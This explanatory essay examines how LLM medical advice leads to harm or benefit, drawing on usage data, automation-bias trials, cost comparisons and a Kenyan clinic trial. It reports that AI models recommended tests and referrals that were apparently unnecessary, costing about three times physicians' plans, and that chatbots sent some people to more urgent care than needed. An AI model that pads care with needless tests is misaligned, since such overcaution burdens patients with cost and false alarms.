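Wrong advice does harm only if someone follows it. Suppose a man with ketoacidosis asks a chatbot what to do, and adds that his wife thinks he just has a stomach bug. The chatbot tells him to see a doctor within two days, as Claude Opus 4.6 usually did when relatives played down the symptoms. He stays at home, treatment starts a day late, and he ends up in intensive care. He might have been treated in time if he had left out his wife's opinion, if the model had ignored it, or if a neighbour had called an ambulance anyway.

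### From a wrong cue to harm

The rate of harm depends on every step between the cue and the patient. All the rates in this example are invented:

| Step | Share of cases that continue |
|---|---|
| A misleading remark enters the prompt | 5% |
| The remark makes the advice wrong | 10% |
| The person accepts the advice | 50% |
| The patient's care changes | 60% |
| The patient is worse off | 20% |

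0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0003, or 30 patients harmed per 100,000 consultations

Halving any one of the rates halves the harm, so a hospital can reduce harm without changing the model, for example by having a pharmacist check prescriptions.

The same tool also prevents some mistakes. Suppose clinicians make an error in 10% of consultations and the tool points out 80% of these errors. The clinician accepts the correction a quarter of the time, and the last two steps have the same rates as before:

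0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0024, or 240 patients spared per 100,000

In this clinic, the tool would spare far more patients than it harmed. But if the clinicians made errors in only 1% of consultations, it would spare 24 patients and harm 30. A model with the same weakness could therefore be worth having in one clinic and not in another.

The steps also depend on each other, which the multiplication does not account for. A doctor who heard the wife say it was a stomach bug may already partly believe it, and so be more likely to accept advice that agrees with her. If that raised acceptance from 50% to 80%, the harm would rise from 30 to 48 per 100,000.

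### What clinicians ask about

A misleading fact about a patient can matter only if the clinician's question includes such facts. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis, published in JAMA in October 2026, of 270 million queries to OpenEvidence. The queries came from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that time.

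An LLM sorted the queries by purpose. About 140 million queries (51.9%) were for clinical decision making, and most of these seem to have been about treatment and management. Only 13.9% of queries were about diagnosis, but most of the experiments on irrelevant and decisive details have tested diagnosis.

Only some treatment questions depend on a particular patient. A doctor who asks for the usual first antibiotic for pneumonia needs a textbook answer, while one who asks which antibiotic suits a patient with failing kidneys and a penicillin allergy needs an answer that uses both facts. The published categories don't separate these two kinds of question. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), Anupam Jena, who led the study, had earlier said that about 60% of searches were about clinical decisions, which he described as questions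 in which a physician gives a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do. Patient-specific questions are therefore probably common on OpenEvidence, though nobody has published an exact share.

They are less typical of medical AI in general. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), with 1,692 respondents, found that doctors mostly used AI for documentation and summaries. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, which doesn't require patient information. Drafting a visit note does, and a mistake in the draft could end up in the next prompt.

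Jena's team also found that clinicians often asked about treatments outside their own specialty. Clinicians most need help with these questions but are also least able to recognise a wrong answer.

### What gets lost between a patient and a chatbot

Members of the public have to supply the facts to an LLM themselves, usually without knowing which ones matter. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested the effect of this in a randomised study, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, by comparing LLMs working alone with people using them. People who used a chatbot to make sense of symptoms did no better than people without one, according to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026). The article attributes this to how people talked with the models rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

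Patients can leave out information the model needs or miss information in its reply. The man with painful urination might describe the pain but not mention Cancun, because he sees no connection or because his girlfriend is in the room. Or he might mention everything, get a reply that lists chlamydia third among five possibilities, and settle on the first. The model's advice can also depend on something the patient has to check, and a frightened person may check it badly.

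Some invented numbers show how much these losses could matter. Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has the decisive facts and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Patients supply those facts in 60% of conversations and act on the right advice 70% of the time:

(0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50) × 0.70 ≈ 52%

A model that was always right when it had the facts would raise the result only to 56%. Keeping the old model but getting the decisive facts into 90% of conversations would raise it to 60%. An exam score is little help in estimating how much is lost when facts are missing or when people act on the answer, because the vignette already contains the facts and a script reads the answer.

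Comparing a model alone with people using it is a good way to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its exchange with the user. The model is at fault if it gets a case wrong even with all the facts, while something went wrong in the exchange if the model gets the case right alone but the person using it doesn't.

The line between them is less clear than this suggests. A doctor who failed to ask about travel would get at least part of the blame for missing the chlamydia, and a chatbot that answers a vague message without asking for more has failed in much the same way. Using patient information well includes recognising when a fact is missing. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Clive Flashman (2026) of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues for teaching the public to use these tools better. That may help, but many people will ask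 a chatbot about chest pain without such training, so teaching the models to ask better questions seems more promising.

### When a clinician accepts bad advice

Doctors know which facts to supply and can recognise many wrong answers, but they are still susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong suggestion because a machine made it.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions given to one group, while the other group got suggestions without errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly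 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial shows that doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by errors in its advice. It is weaker evidence that the flawed advice made them do worse than they would have alone. As *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains, the comparison was with doctors who got error-free advice, and good advice probably raised their scores. If doctors would have scored 75 without the tool (all numbers here are invented), scores of 85 with good advice and 74 with flawed advice would mean that the errors did little more than cancel the tool's benefit, while scores of 76 and 65 would mean that flawed advice left doctors well below their unaided level. The researchers also chose how many errors to insert, so the size of the effect can't be applied to a tool that makes errors at its own rate.

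Access to an unaltered model seems to help physicians. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did better on several patient care tasks than physicians without it. They also spent longer on each case and made safer decisions. The extra time could explain part of the improvement, because a doctor who thinks about a case for longer may do better even if the advice is mediocre.

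#### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also go wrong by overruling a model that is right. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that an August 2026 JAMA article raised the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because clinicians are not always good judges of when to trust a model.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A supervising doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors, which is impressive, but also overrules 9 of its 90 right answers and gets those cases wrong:

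90 + 5 − 9 = 86

The doctor caught half of the model's errors but still made the overall result worse by overruling right answers. As models improve, there are more right answers to overrule, so supervision gets harder to justify on accuracy alone.

However, this assumes that the doctor and the model have the same information. A doctor in the room can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or may know that the weight in the record predates a long illness. Tests that give doctors and models the same vignette don't measure this advantage.

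### Advice that adds tests

If clinicians accepted everything that LLMs recommend, patients would get many more tests. In October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published a study in NEJM AI in which 24 AI systems wrote care plans for 200 outpatient and emergency visits. The team compared the plans with those of the treating physicians and priced both at 2026 Medicare rates. The figures for 20 general-purpose models come from TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026):

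| Average cost per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| All recommended care | $97 | $314 |

In Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the models' plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians', and even the cheapest model's plans averaged $209. About half of the extra $217 came from tests, and most of the rest came from referrals to specialists. Plans from four systems built for medicine were no cheaper. Telling the models to be careful with money reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

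The physicians had ordered no tests in 66.5% of the visits. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, usually a blood count, a metabolic panel, a thyroid test, blood fats and a measure of long-term blood sugar. A model that suggests much the same panel for a sore shoulder and a rash is not using information about the patient's problem to choose tests. Chatbots in the triage tests similarly sent some people to more urgent care than they needed.

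Part of the gap can be explained without assuming the models were wrong. The physicians had examined the patients, while the models had only read a note, and someone who can't examine a patient has more reason to order tests. Notes are also incomplete, so a physician may have skipped a thyroid test because last month's result was normal, without writing down the reason. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out.

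By contrast, *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) reports that LLMs only occasionally recommend low-value tests. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can reject a scan that is plainly useless for a given complaint and still add a routine blood panel when someone asks it for a complete plan.

Nobody acted on the 200 plans, so $314 is what the recommended care would have cost, not what was spent. If doctors accepted a fifth of the extra orders (a share made up for illustration), the added cost would be about $43 per visit instead of $217. Needless tests can also harm patients, since a false alarm can lead to a biopsy.

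### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most complete evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first gave the officers reminders based on decision trees, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of cases. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice.

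One officer, Njeri, told a reporter that she heard a whooshing sound when she listened to a baby's heart through her stethoscope. She said she would have missed the problem on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her (Michigan Public, 2026). The tool could help only because she had listened to the baby's chest. A specialist confirmed that the baby had a heart defect.

#### Bad advice in the notes

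*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured several steps between bad advice and harm. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice.

| Step | Visits |
|---|---|
| All reviewed visits | 1,469 |
| The model's advice was potentially harmful | 115 (7.8%) |
| The officer adopted the harmful advice, fully or partly | 67 (58% of the 115) |
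| Follow-up found that the patient was worse off | 0 |

None of the 67 patients whose officer adopted harmful advice was injured, which is reassuring but doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If such advice injured 4% of these patients, a sample of 67 would still include no injuries about 6% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a rate of up to roughly 2 injured patients per 1,000 visits.

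The officers' notes were a bigger source of risk than the model. Of the notes they wrote before seeing any advice, 547 (37%) raised a safety concern, most often an unsuitable medicine. The tool helped reduce or remove the risk in 118 visits. In another 362, it gave helpful guidance but the officer kept the original plan.

Agweyu and colleagues report that officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Inertia, rather than a bias towards bad advice, may explain much of this gap. When the team audited the most serious cases, many turned out to be judgement calls, and in most of them the model had failed to flag a mistake already in the officer's note. An officer "adopts" such advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change. Officers changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so advice that required no change was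 more likely to be counted as adopted.

The review also contains examples of failures that belong to the model and failures that belong to the exchange:

| What happened | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|
| The advice for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen left out a pregnancy test | The model, which had her age, sex and symptom |
| The model read "FGC", the clinics' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision | The exchange, though a careful reader would have doubted that meaning |
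| The model called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level | Either, depending on whether anyone had told it to allow for altitude |
| An officer read helpful advice and kept the risky plan | The exchange |

A better model would probably fix the first problem and perhaps the second and third, but it wouldn't help with the last, which was by far the most common. Some officers had reason for their distrust, because the tool sometimes recommended tests or drugs that the clinics didn't have.

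#### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

Penda then redesigned the tool to step in at key moments without sending officers too many alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* also reports that a study of about 40,000 visits with this kind of tool found more complete notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial, run from April to July 2025, of whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because officers who used it for some patients could apply what they learned to the others. The tool was still based on GPT-4o, but it now checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which officers could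 ignore.

Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each had been in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, a missed diagnosis and death. Family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

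This can happen when the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| Treatment failures (invented) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
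| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were common. The planned analysis corrected for this by adjusting for the clinic and the officer. Still, the unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, so the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment.

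#### What the null result can exclude

The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large is unlikely, because it lies just outside the confidence interval. A second analysis gave a slightly wider range, from 0.50 to 1.12. If 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a treatment failure, the main interval means anything from about 9 fewer failures to 1 or 2 more. The trial's own estimate, from the second analysis, is between 13 fewer and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

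The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to show whether the tool is useful. The results are compatible with a small increase in failures and also with a reduction of a fifth, which would be well worth having at 4 cents per patient.

The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding of fewer errors, because most errors never lead to a treatment failure. More than a third of the notes in the safety review raised a concern, yet only about 2% of the patients in the trial had a treatment failure within two weeks. Suppose that officers' errors caused a quarter of all failures and the tool prevented 15% of those errors (both numbers are invented). Failures would then fall by:

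0.02 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.00075, or less than 1 per 1,000 patients

A trial with 9,000 patients couldn't detect that. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of, say, noticing high blood pressure.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the officer had the tool. But officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, and they may not always have acted on them. Most of the specific actions the team checked were about equally common with and without the tool. For example, among feverish patients in the relevant sample, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it.

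Officers also often disregarded good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%. In these clinics, rejecting good advice was a much more common problem than automation bias.

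The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous, but it was too small to detect rare harm. Fourteen patients whose officer had the tool died or went into hospital, as did 17 whose officer didn't. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these outcomes by 70% or nearly doubled them. The team estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. If misleading remarks harmed 30 patients per 100,000, as in the invented example, only one or two of the 4,693 patients in the tool group would have been harmed.
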